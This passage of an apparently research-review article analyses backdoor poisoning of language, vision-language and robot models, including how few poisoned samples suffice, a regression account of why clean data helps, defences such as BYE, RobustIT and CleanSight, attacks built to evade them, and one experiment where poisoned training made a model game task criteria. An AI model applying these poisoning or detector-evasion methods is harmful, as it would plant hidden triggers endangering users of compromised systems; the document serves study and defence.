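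After training on 5,000 poisoned lists, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question included the trigger name and never without it. Longer training can't explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of updates still had no effect. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

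Two other experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning.

| Poisoned samples | Behaviour | Without clean samples | With clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 requests for a bird, answered with obsolete names | Answering as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% (20,000 added) |
| 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reading other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% (9,000 added) |

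The digit experiment used a small image classifier and is the closest of the three to the attacks on VLMs, since its trigger is a patch. The classifier labelled patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without clean samples in training. The clean samples mattered for 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never had the patch in training. The other two experiments also used test questions that had little in common with the training task. These results therefore concern how far a backdoor spreads beyond the kind of input the attacker poisoned, as well as whether the model learns one at all.

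A test with a more harmful behaviour had a weaker result. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. In the poisoned ones, a system prompt asked the assistant to game the criterion for a task, and it did. When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 20% were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. The 6.7% and 15.7% are the highest rates reached during training, and most answers remained harmless.

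### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a model that has only two features, the task and the trigger. In the German experiment, the task is continuing a list of numbers and the trait is answering in German.

| Example | Task | Trigger | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sample | present | present | present |
| Clean sample | present | absent | absent |
| Test question with the trigger name | absent | present | to be predicted |

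The poisoned samples alone can't show whether the trait belongs to the task or to the trigger, because both are always there. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the amounts of the trait that the model attributes to each, where 1 is the full trait. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, training minimises

$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

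The first term is the error on the poisoned samples, and the second is the error on the clean ones. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because a whole task is a far stronger feature than a single name, and changing a strong feature slightly changes the output a lot.

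In their illustration, $a$ is 50 and $c$ is 1,500. Without clean data, the penalty is 50 for attributing the whole trait to the task and 1,500 for attributing it to the trigger, so the model mostly attributes the trait to the task. The test question doesn't involve the task, so the trait doesn't appear. Adding 5,000 clean samples of the same task raises the first penalty to 5,050, so attributing the trait to the trigger now has the lower penalty.

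Setting the derivatives to zero gives the part of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

| Poisoned samples | Clean samples | Match, $q$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | none | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | none | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

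Clarke and colleagues assume only that the trait appears more often as $L$ rises, so $L$ is not a success rate, and they chose the constants for illustration. Still, the formula reproduces the main pattern, in which neither more poison alone nor unrelated clean data helps, but matching clean data helps up to a limit set by the number of poisoned samples.

The formula uses the number of each kind of sample, not the share of poisoned data, and compares each number with $c$, the penalty for relying on the trigger. If the formula is right, two datasets with the same share of poisoned samples can produce quite different backdoors, as Clarke and colleagues found in their experiments.

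### How far the homeopathic results reach

As the formula suggests, the kind of clean data affected the results. In the German test, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions lowered the rate from 33.6% to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. In the test with gamed tasks, a set of general instructions still raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%, while a set of school mathematics problems did not raise it.

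The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned samples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect and 1,500 produced German answers 70.0% of the time. The exact threshold is unclear, since three sets of runs with 500 poisoned lists reached average peaks of 21%, 10% and 3%.

Too much clean data could weaken the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists, the rate tended to fall once batches of 128 contained, on average, less than one poisoned list. That limit can't be general, because Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on one sample at a time and the backdoor still worked in their largest sets, where more than 99.9% of the updates contained no poison. Their poisoned samples openly displayed the target behaviour, which is a much stronger signal than a list of numbers.

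The regression model doesn't explain several results. Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model in the study, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. According to the formula, no number of poisoned lists should be enough without clean data. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into updates, also determined whether the German backdoor appeared, but the formula doesn't include the optimiser.

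Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from two small language models and one tiny classifier, with poisoned data they constructed. They trained the language models almost entirely with LoRA and used the same name as the trigger in most experiments. Control runs and repeated training make the effect convincing under those conditions. It is unknown whether the effect appears by accident in a real tuning set.

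A developer might test a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone. Clarke and colleagues show that this test can reveal no problem even though the same batch creates a backdoor when mixed with other data.

### Signs of a fixed count in VLMs

A proper test for VLMs would copy the design of Souly and colleagues by tuning the same VLM on, say, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 clean samples while holding the trigger, the target response and the number of poisoned samples constant. The attacks on OpenFlamingo weren't designed this way, but Liang and colleagues used tuning sets of different sizes, and their results for two ordinary image triggers, BadNets and Blended, allow a rough comparison. The BadNets figures come from the VL-Trojan preprint and the Blended figures from the later work on domain shift.

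| Trigger | Poisoned samples | Size of tuning set | Share | ASR on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | about 58 | about 23,000 | 0.25% | 0.66% |
| BadNets | 116 | about 72,500 | 0.16% | 26.80% |
| BadNets | 116 | about 23,000 | 0.5% | 37.30% |
| Blended | 23 | about 23,000 | 0.1% | 44.88% |
| Blended | 116 | about 23,000 | 0.5% | 92.10% |
| Blended | 700 | 350,000 | 0.2% | 99.48% |

For BadNets and Blended, the attack success rate rises with the number of poisoned samples but not with their share of the data. BadNets succeeded far more often with 116 samples at 0.16% than with 58 samples at 0.25%. Blended likewise did better at 0.2% of a large set than at 0.5% of a small one. VL-Trojan's own triggers are less informative here because they worked nearly every time with 116 samples in either set, so their success rates could hardly differ between the sets.

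The comparison has several flaws. The sets of 23,000 and 72,500 samples involve different tasks, and the set of 350,000 mixes many sources. Training on a larger set also involves more updates, and each figure comes from a single run. The table is therefore too flawed to calculate a minimum from, but its figures fit poorly with the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed share of poisoned samples.

In BadSem, 50 poisoned samples worked about twice as well alongside 5,000 clean samples as alongside 1,000. Extra clean data shouldn't help if either the number or the share of poisoned samples decides. Homeopathic learning does predict that it would help, because many ordinary questions mention an object that really is in the picture, which gives the model the contrast it needs with the poisoned samples. But the larger set also gave the model more updates, and the run with 3,000 clean samples did worst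 of all despite having 150 poisoned ones, so chance may be the better explanation.

The negative-sample results in *BackdoorVLM* fit the regression account more closely. Qwen2.5-VL made little use of a small patch until the training set included negative samples. These samples ruled out the trigger word alone as an explanation for the poisoned answers, much as clean number lists ruled out the task alone.

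Most ordinary visual instruction tuning sets already provide such contrast, because they contain thousands of clean photographs with the same kinds of question as the poisoned ones. An attacker who poisons common captions would therefore not need to add contrasting data. Such data could be scarcer for an unusual type of image, such as medical scans, if the attacker supplied most of the examples.

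The regression model may also explain why the count differs so much between VLM attacks. The parameter $c$ is inversely proportional to the square of the trigger's strength as a feature. Doubling the strength cuts $c$ to a quarter, and with plenty of matching clean data, the number of poisoned samples needed for a given $L$ falls by the same factor. A patch that barely changes the output of a frozen encoder would have a very high $c$, while VL-Trojan's optimised patch, which worked with 23 samples, would have a low one. Clarke and colleagues don't apply their model to VLMs, so this is an extrapolation, but it agrees with the earlier calculation for a linear detector. If it holds, the number of poisoned samples needed would be near-constant only for a given trigger, target, model and training recipe, and 250 samples, or 23, might not be enough for a different attack.

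### Phantasia and the attacker who controls training

Training-level attacks provide little evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters, even when researchers report how much data they used. In *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026), for example, the attacker is a company or individual who trains a compromised VLM and distributes it. Faint noise on the picture makes the model answer a hidden question instead of the user's. A user who asks for a description might get an advertising slogan inspired by the scene.

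The attacker makes a poisoned counterpart of each of $N$ clean triplets, so half of the data is always poisoned. Enlarging this dataset raises the number of poisoned samples but not their share. A data-level attacker could hardly supply half of someone else's tuning set without being noticed.

The training procedure also teaches the model some of what it would have to learn from poisoned samples in other attacks. Tran and Nguyen first train a teacher model on the hidden question, then train the final model to match the teacher's word probabilities and attend to the same parts of the picture. Each poisoned sample therefore carries much more information than an image paired with a target response. An attacker who can only contribute data cannot add these signals.

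The success rates are also on different scales. Phantasia's ASR measures how similar the model's answer is to a reference answer. On the Flickr8k captioning set, the original BLIP model had an ASR of 20.42% after the attack, although a separate check found that all of its answers to triggered pictures served the attacker's goal. The four older attacks that Tran and Nguyen adapted for comparison had ASRs between 12% and 17% and also passed that check every time. A backdoor that works on every input can therefore have an ASR of only 20% in this study, whereas the same figure for VL-Trojan would mean that four out of five attempts failed.

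## Detecting and removing the backdoor

A developer can delete poisoned samples before tuning, change the tuning so that the model doesn't learn from them, or check each input once the model is in use. Someone who downloads a finished model, such as the one Phantasia's attacker gives away, can usually only check inputs. The number of poisoned samples also matters, because a method that works against 1,500 may fail against 30.

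### Finding a cluster in the training data

VL-Trojan needs few samples because its trigger makes the visual encoder place poisoned images close to each other and far from clean ones. This clustering could also make them detectable. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues propose a two-step filter. The developer first calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of training images and selects those in very similar pairs. Some of these will be clean, such as two photographs of the same beach, so the developer then compares the selected images with the rest of the dataset. A clean beach photograph should resemble many other images, while a poisoned image should resemble very few outside its own cluster. The developer deletes the selected images that have low similarity to the rest of the dataset and tunes the model on the remaining data.

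Liang and colleagues did not test the filter, so its accuracy is unknown, but the calculation is feasible. LADD's 23,000 images form about 264 million pairs. If 23 of the images were poisoned, 253 of those pairs would consist of two poisoned images.

Isolation from clean images probably makes an attack with few samples easier to detect. Unlike someone reading a random part of the data, the filter doesn't depend much on the number of poisoned samples, because a poisoned image needs only one close neighbour to stand out in the first step. The filter would probably miss an ordinary patch, because the encoder barely separates patched images from clean ones, but ordinary patches usually need more samples. Even a filter that catches only isolated images could therefore force the attacker to poison more samples.

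The filter would have to find nearly all the poisoned samples. If an attacker puts 116 samples into LADD and the filter removes four out of five, about 23 remain, which was enough for VL-Trojan to work on most inputs. If the filter wrongly deleted 1% of the clean images, the developer would lose only 230 samples. However, a few dozen X-rays in a set of ordinary photographs would also form a tight, distant cluster, so the filter might delete data that is hard to replace.

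An attacker could also give up part of the isolation by leaving out the clustering loss. The filter's first step relies on the clustering, and VL-Trojan did only about eight percentage points worse without this loss in the component tests. Whether this would avoid detection depends on how much clustering the shared patch causes on its own.

The filter would miss some attacks. Patches designed on a surrogate encoder hardly separate poisoned images from clean ones in the victim's encoder, and BadSem's edited-question variants don't change the images. VL-Trojan's text trigger shifts the instruction embeddings, so a developer could try comparing those in the same way, but the proposal covers only images.

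Liang and colleagues suggest two other defences, which they also did not test. One is to add noise or random transformations to the images during tuning. Without these changes, a frozen encoder gives a poisoned image the same embedding in every pass over the data, which makes the link to the target response easy to learn. The other is to use a more detailed system prompt with clean examples. A simple one did little against BadSem.

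### Using the backdoor to find the poison

Another way to clean a dataset is to let the backdoor form and then look for samples that activate it. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. BYE uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation.

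The developer first tunes the model on the whole suspicious dataset. The tuned model then processes every training sample again, and BYE records how much attention it gives each part of the picture (576 vectors in LLaVA-1.5) at the first step of its answer. The attention is spread over the relevant objects in a clean picture, but in some layers it concentrates on the trigger in a poisoned one. Rong and colleagues call this concentration attention collapse.

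They measure the spread with Shannon entropy. If $a_t$ is the share of the picture's attention that goes to vector $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{576} a_t \log a_t$$

Perfectly even attention gives an entropy of 6.36. The entropy falls to 3.87 if one vector receives half the attention and the others share the rest equally, and to 0.96 if one vector receives 90%.

Not every layer shows the difference. For each layer, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the samples and calculates how far apart they are:

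$$\text{BSI} = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of the two curves, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. Curves centred on 5.0 and 3.5, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, would score 3. BYE keeps the layers with high scores, averages each sample's entropy over them, and fits two curves again, this time to these averages. It deletes the samples in the lower group, and the developer tunes the model once more on the remaining data.

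Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (8 billion), both tuned with LoRA. They report attack success rates near zero and no real loss of performance on clean inputs. BYE needs no clean reference data and no information about the trigger, which helps a company that knows nothing about a customer's dataset. But it requires tuning the model twice, and it works only if the first tuned model learns the backdoor well enough for its attention to change.

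### Making the trigger harder to learn

A developer can avoid the second round of tuning by making the backdoor harder to learn during the first. RobustIT, introduced by Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, adds two safeguards to ordinary tuning. It is meant for models such as Otter, in which only the connector and the token embeddings are trainable.

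The first safeguard relies on the idea that a backdoor needs the same trigger each time, while the meaning of a photograph or question survives small changes. During tuning, the developer alters each picture by shifting its colours or flipping it horizontally, and each instruction by dropping words or replacing them with synonyms. An extra loss then penalises differences between the original and altered versions:

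$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|H(I) - H(A_v(I))\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|E(x) - E(A_t(x))\|^2$$

$H(I)$ is the connector's output for a picture $I$, $E(x)$ is the embedding of an instruction $x$, and $A_v$ and $A_t$ make the alterations. The developer multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the usual loss.

The argument is more convincing for text than for images. Dropping words sometimes removes a trigger word, and the loss then makes the instruction's embedding the same with and without the trigger. But flipping an image only moves the trigger patch to the other side, and changing the image's colours leaves the patch in place. The loss could therefore teach the connector to recognise the patch in more positions and colours, which would make the backdoor more robust.

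The second safeguard acts on the connector, where Xun and colleagues observe that some channels respond abnormally strongly in poisoned models. RobustIT tracks channel responses in the current batch and earlier ones, and suppresses channels that respond too strongly. This could help with patches that the first safeguard doesn't remove.

In tests with seven attacks on COCO and Flickr30K, RobustIT reduced the ASR by more than 99%, to almost zero. Captioning scores stayed the same or improved, and the training overhead was less than 15%. Xun and colleagues used a version of Otter with a language model of about one billion parameters, and tested it with zero or one example in the prompt. They assume an attacker who can put triggers in images and instructions, may know the visual encoder, and can poison up to 5% of the data.

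These conditions are closer to those in the VL-Trojan experiments than to those in experiments on LLaVA, where the language model is usually also trainable. RobustIT regularises the connector and the token embeddings, so a large trainable language model might still learn the trigger.

### How CleanSight works

A model that someone else tuned may already contain a backdoor when a user gets it. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSight, which checks each input as the model answers and leaves the parameters unchanged. It requires access to the model's attention and about 200 clean examples.

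Older defences of this kind alter the picture to try to destroy the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that this works on a poisoned CLIP model trained from scratch but barely affects a backdoored LLaVA. When they instead evened out the model's attention over the picture, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still fully visible. They conclude that the backdoor depends on an abnormal shift of attention from the user's question to the picture, which they call attention stealing.

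The shift is easiest to see in the middle layers, where the model combines the picture with the question. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own attention weights. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, CleanSight calculates

$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\text{attention to the picture}}{\text{attention to the question}}$$

As a hypothetical example, an attention head might give 10% of its attention to the picture and 40% to the question, a ratio of 0.25. The rest goes to other tokens, such as the system prompt. With a trigger in the picture, the shares might be 30% and 20%, a ratio of 1.5.

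CleanSight collects these ratios from three layers into a vector $s$ and compares it with the clean examples, whose ratios have means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$d(s) = \left\| \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma} \right\|_2$$

CleanSight treats an input as suspicious if its distance is greater than that of 99% of the clean examples. It then finds the picture vectors that receive attention above a set threshold from at least one head, and reduces the attention they receive in all later layers to nearly zero. The model still answers the question, using what it took from those vectors in earlier layers.

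This correction may remove more than the trigger. The main tests used a threshold of 0.0001. If a head spread just 6% of its attention evenly over the picture's 576 vectors, every vector would exceed that threshold. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that a threshold ten times higher still brought the ASR close to zero and left the answers nearly as good as those for clean pictures.

Deleting 90% of the vectors at random left the attack success rate at 98.8% or more, so choosing the right ones is essential. Detection also matters, because when Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to every input, the VQA score on clean questions dropped by 9 to 14 points.

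### CleanSight's main results

For the main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the connector of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 samples, half of them poisoned. They tested six attacks on each of four datasets. The attacks were meant to make the model output a fixed sentence, either as the whole response or inserted into it. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 92.1% to 100% across the 24 cases. CleanSight reduced it to at most 4.7%.

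Blurring the images never brought the attack success rate below 84%. ZIP, which degrades each image and then reconstructs it with an image generator, reduced the rate to under 8% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, but left it at 34% or more for the other five attacks.

Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/256, so each test probably used 256 inputs. With a sample that small, a true rate of about 1% could still produce a result of 0%.

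Zhang and colleagues describe performance on clean inputs as almost unchanged, which is true in most cases but not all. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the VLOOD model's score fell from 66.5 to 53.3. The reported false-alarm rates of at most 8% can't explain this drop, because even correcting every clean input cost only 9 to 14 points on VQAv2. Either CleanSight raised far more false alarms in this case or the scores vary considerably between tests. In another test with VLOOD, the score rose by 11 points.

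CleanSight also worked on InstructBLIP, Qwen2-VL and four sizes of Qwen3-VL, with attack success rates of 0% for all three attacks tested. On LLaVA-1.5 tuned with LoRA, between 0% and 5.1% of triggered inputs still produced the target output.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know how CleanSight works and control the training. These attackers added a penalty that kept the attention ratio low, kept the distance $d$ small, or spread attention evenly over the picture. CleanSight still reduced the ASR to 0% in seven of nine cases. The other two involved ISSBA, whose ASR was 7.4% with the attention-ratio penalty and 4.2% with the distance penalty.

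Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide the shift of attention without weakening the backdoor. Some results fit this claim, such as the drop in ISSBA's undefended ASR from nearly 100% to 52.7% with the second penalty. But the first penalty left the undefended ASRs at 98.4% or higher, so hiding the shift doesn't always weaken the backdoor noticeably.

### From 1,500 poisoned samples to three

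The supplementary tests at lower poisoning rates are closer to what a data-level attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues kept the rest of the training setup the same, so rates of 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% correspond to 1,500, 300, 30 and 3 poisoned samples. Each cell gives the ASR on VQAv2 without CleanSight, then with it.

| Poisoned samples | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 98.8%, 0% |
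| 300 | 98.8%, 0% | 92.6%, 0% | 37.1%, 0.03% |
| 30 | 100%, 0% | 87.5%, 2.7% | 57.0%, 2.3% |
| 3 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The value of 0.03% is probably a mistake, because a single success in 256 inputs would give 0.39%. With 30 poisoned samples, CleanSight detected all triggered inputs for BadNets and 97% for the other two attacks, while wrongly flagging 1% to 7% of clean inputs. So the attention shift doesn't seem to require a heavily poisoned dataset. No backdoor formed with three poisoned samples, and the tests didn't cover amounts between 3 and 30, where a backdoor might work only part of the time.

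Without a defence, an ordinary BadNets patch worked on every input after 30 poisoned samples, close to VL-Trojan's 23 with an optimised trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 samples with a small patch gave an ASR of 0% for a fixed sentence on the same model, although the poisoning rate was also about 1%. Liang likewise found that BadNets failed on LLaVA at a poisoning rate of 5% when few parameters were trainable.

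This difference could come from the patch size, the learning rate, the number of training passes or the narrower training task, but not from the number or share of poisoned examples. Learning rate alone made a large difference when Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5.

The results also vary in ways that a single run can't explain. For example, ISSBA worked better with 30 samples than with 300, probably because of chance or unstable training. The table is therefore good evidence that a few dozen ordinary samples can be enough under some conditions, but it doesn't establish a reliable minimum.

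### Poisoned samples with believable captions

The simplest inspection is to check whether each response matches its image. VL-Trojan's banana captions would fail this check. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) designed a data-level attack to pass it by altering the image but not the caption.

CBV uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, to redraw the most important part of a clean picture. It steers the redrawing so that CLIP finds features of a triggered picture in the new one. The new picture still looks natural and still matches its caption. During tuning, the victim model links the hidden features to the content of the caption. Later, when the attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of people, the model describes them as dogs. The poisoned captions presumably mention dogs, since the model has to learn the target word somewhere.

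At a poisoning rate of 5%, CBV had attack success rates of 83.6% to 87.7% on four VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Five earlier attacks that leave labels unchanged, designed for image or video classifiers, never exceeded 15%. VL-Trojan, which uses false captions, reached 87.7% to 94.9% in the same comparison.

An attacker who wants captions believable enough to pass inspection may need more poisoned samples than one who expects no inspection. CBV's ASR on LLaVA-1.5 was about 60% with 2% of the data poisoned and approached 80% with 4%. Guo and colleagues report only percentages, but 2% would be 100 samples in a dataset of 5,000 and about 2,400 in COCO's 118,000 training pictures.

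Guo and colleagues tested four older defences, and all largely failed. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons from the model, had no effect on the attack success rate even after removing 10% of them, by which point performance on clean inputs had begun to fall. TIJO, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, detected about 30% of the backdoors. Neural Cleanse, which also searches for a trigger, gave poisoned samples scores well below its usual detection threshold.

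The fourth was STRIP, the overlay test that had also missed most triggered inputs in the composite attack. Guo and colleagues attribute its failure to the trigger's natural appearance. The target may matter just as much. CBV replaces one concept, so the rest of the caption can still change with the picture, which leaves STRIP far less to detect than a fixed sentence would.

Guo and colleagues did not test CBV against BYE, RobustIT or CleanSight, so their claim that even the best defences fail is too strong. CleanSight reduced the ASR of Blended, which also covers the whole picture, to under 3% in every test. But it was less effective against TrojVLM, which preserves most of the normal answer and, according to Zhang and colleagues, probably shifts attention less. CBV preserves even more of the answer. The cosine-similarity filter might do better than a human inspector, since CBV is designed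 to give its poisoned pictures features of triggered ones, although their features may not cluster tightly enough.

### Answers that change with the picture

Phantasia avoids inspection that looks for suspicious answers. To show why an attack needs to do this, Tran and Nguyen adapted two older defences to VLMs and found that both worked well against existing attacks.

The first, STRIP-P, mixes a picture with five others and measures the perplexity of each answer. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the perplexity stays nearly the same, whereas answers to a clean picture vary. The method separated almost all triggered pictures from clean ones for Shadowcast and AnyDoor, an attack with fixed responses. The text refers to the variance of the perplexity, but the published algorithm returns its mean.

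The second, ONION-R, looks for planted text in the answer. For each word $s_i$ in an answer $s$, it calculates how much the perplexity falls when that word is removed:

$$F_i = \text{PPL}(s) - \text{PPL}(s_{\setminus i})$$

A word that doesn't fit has a high score. ONION-R repeatedly deletes the highest-scoring word until the scores look normal, then deletes everything between the first and last words it removed. This reduced the ASR of TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%. The backdoor remains in the model, but the user no longer sees the planted text. VL-Trojan's banana sentence would probably pass this test because it is fluent and forms the whole answer, although STRIP-P should detect that it never changes.

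Phantasia's answers to its hidden question are fluent and vary with the picture. ONION-R removed nothing from them, and the ASR stayed the same.

STRIP-P failed only when the hidden question called for the same kind of answer as the user's. It reliably detected the attack when a caption request produced a short answer such as "A house", or a short question produced a full sentence. To evade detection, the hidden question also has to apply to most pictures, since a question about sport would produce the same refusal again and again. Tran and Nguyen's formula for this seems reversed, because it gives a high score to questions about things most pictures don't contain.

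Tran and Nguyen's attacker controls the training, but this kind of evasion may not require that control. When they trained a model directly on the desired answers, without a teacher model to imitate, the ASR fell by only 1.8 points on captions and 1.1 points on OKVQA. An attacker who controls only the data could write such answers too, although Tran and Nguyen did not test how few poisoned samples would be enough.

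Tran and Nguyen also claim that Phantasia can evade attention-based defences, but they did not test it against CleanSight or any other defence of this kind. Their evidence is example attention maps in which the model attends to a surfboard when it writes "surf" and to the waves when it writes "waves". The training encourages this by making the final model copy the teacher's attention.

The maps show which parts of a picture receive attention in the last layer, while CleanSight compares attention to the picture with attention to the user's question in the middle layers. A model that ignores the question may well give it less attention, which would raise CleanSight's ratio even if the map looks normal. Phantasia's faint noise covers the whole picture, so a bright spot on the map would be unlikely in any case.

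### Combined triggers and few poisoned samples

CleanSight has encouraging results with 30 poisoned samples, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on image triggers. Rong and colleagues also describe an attacker who changes the images but not the questions. Xun and colleagues include triggers in both and consider an attacker who poisons up to 5% of the data, which would be 1,150 samples in LADD. A combined trigger with only a few dozen poisoned samples is harder for each of these methods to handle, for different reasons.

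BYE and CleanSight work only if the image part of the trigger affects the model's attention. In *BackdoorVLM*, VL-Trojan's patch had little effect on LLaVA-1.5 unless the training data included negative samples. Without them, the model probably attends little to the patch, so BYE might keep the poisoned samples. Negative samples should make the patch easier for both methods to detect, so a trigger that needs both its image and text parts may be easier to find than one whose image part does nothing.

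CleanSight might still flag a text trigger. If the trigger word draws attention away from the picture, the ratio falls, and CleanSight's distance measure increases for unusually low ratios as well as high ones. But the correction removes only picture vectors, so the trigger word would remain in the question. Refusing to answer a flagged input would therefore be safer than correcting it. CleanSight's ratio would also need a new definition for OpenFlamingo, whose picture vectors are not in the same sequence as the words.

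Having few poisoned samples causes different problems for BYE and RobustIT. BYE has to fit one of its two curves to the poisoned samples. If only 23 of 23,000 samples are poisoned, that curve might instead fit an ordinary difference in the data, such as close-ups versus crowded scenes, and BYE would then delete clean data. RobustIT compares responses across batches. With 16 samples per batch, about one batch in 60 would contain any poisoned samples, which may be too few to detect.

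A defender can also check the user's question. The original ONION removes out-of-place words from the input, and it might well remove VL-Trojan's string of odd characters or the rare symbols in MABA. It would have more trouble with Huang and colleagues' composite attack, which uses an ordinary word as its text trigger.

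## Driving and robot models, and how poisoned data could reach them

Some VLMs answer questions about traffic for self-driving cars, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Researchers planted backdoors in both kinds of model in 2026. The driving attack used a combined trigger and poisoned up to 10% of the data. The robot attack replaced only five of 500 demonstrations, but the attacker also controlled the training.

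### Graffiti and a change of language

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents the driving attack, GLA. The image part of its trigger is graffiti on a wall or barrier, which an image generator paints into the street scene in varying styles and places, leaving vehicles and pedestrians untouched. The text part is a change of language, for example from English to Chinese. The translated question means the same as the original and contains no strange words, so a filter that looks for out-of-place words would probably find nothing to remove.

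Wang, Liang and colleagues attacked DriveVLM, which answers questions about pictures from six cameras around a car. They attacked two versions, with 235 million and 769 million parameters, both much smaller than LLaVA. DriveVLM uses the same CLIP visual encoder as OpenFlamingo. The researchers froze the original parameters and trained added LoRA matrices for 15 passes over DriveLM-nuScenes, a set of questions and answers about driving scenes.

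The table gives the ASR at poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. In each row, training and testing used the same kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Translated question only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Both (GLA) | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |
| Overlaid pattern (Blended) | 60%, 90%, 95% | 50%, 70%, 75% |
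| Small patch (BadNets) | 20%, 25%, 40% | 30%, 35%, 45% |

The abstract of the GLA paper reports an ASR of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0% at a poisoning rate of 10%. But in the paper's results, the ASR at that rate was 100% on both models, and 90% is the larger model's average over the three poisoning rates. The larger model never produced the target output on clean inputs, while the smaller one did on 0.56% of them at the 10% rate.

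These percentages come from very small tests. Every ASR is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 triggered inputs per test. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would succeed on all 20 inputs in about one test in eight. The smaller model's false-positive rates fit tests with 180 to 195 clean inputs, so 0.56% is a single false activation.

Here too, the text part of the trigger accounts for most of the attack's success. On the larger model, the translated question alone succeeded on about 57 of 60 inputs across the three rates, and the full trigger on 54. Wang, Liang and colleagues argue that the graffiti makes the backdoor more selective, because the smaller model's average false-positive rate was 0.19% with both parts and 0.36% with the translated question only. If the test sizes above are right, those rates correspond to one false activation with both parts and two with the question only.

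They also state that the backdoor activates only when graffiti and the other language appear together, but they never tested the GLA model with only one part of its trigger, and the other rows of the table come from separately trained models. They mention no negative samples, and *BackdoorVLM* found that models trained without them usually respond to the text part alone. A passenger who asks a question in Chinese might therefore activate the backdoor on a street with no graffiti.

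Wang, Liang and colleagues report that the attack improves the model's ordinary answers, which would make it harder to notice. BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, rose at every poisoning rate, but two other measures, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell at every rate on both models. The authors think the graffiti teaches the model to ignore irrelevant background. But BLEU-1 also rose in most runs with an ordinary BadNets patch, so the graffiti is probably not the reason for the rise.

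Nobody tested GLA on a real vehicle or with real graffiti. All the test pictures came from the dataset, with graffiti added by the image generator. The model could have learned to recognise traces left by the generator instead of the graffiti, as may have happened with BadSem's recoloured pictures. Real graffiti would also have to trigger the backdoor from different distances and angles and in different light. DriveVLM only answers questions in these experiments, so they don't show what a car would do after a wrong answer.

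The paper doesn't give the number of training samples, so the poisoning rates can't be converted into counts.

### A cup as the trigger

Robots controlled by VLAs learn from demonstrations, recordings of a robot carrying out a task. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, worked mainly with LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. For one group of ten tasks, they replaced five of the 500 demonstrations. In the replacements, an extra cup stands on the table, and the robot puts it on a plate instead of following the instruction.

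The cup is the trigger. The instruction stays the same, so this is an image trigger and not a combined one.

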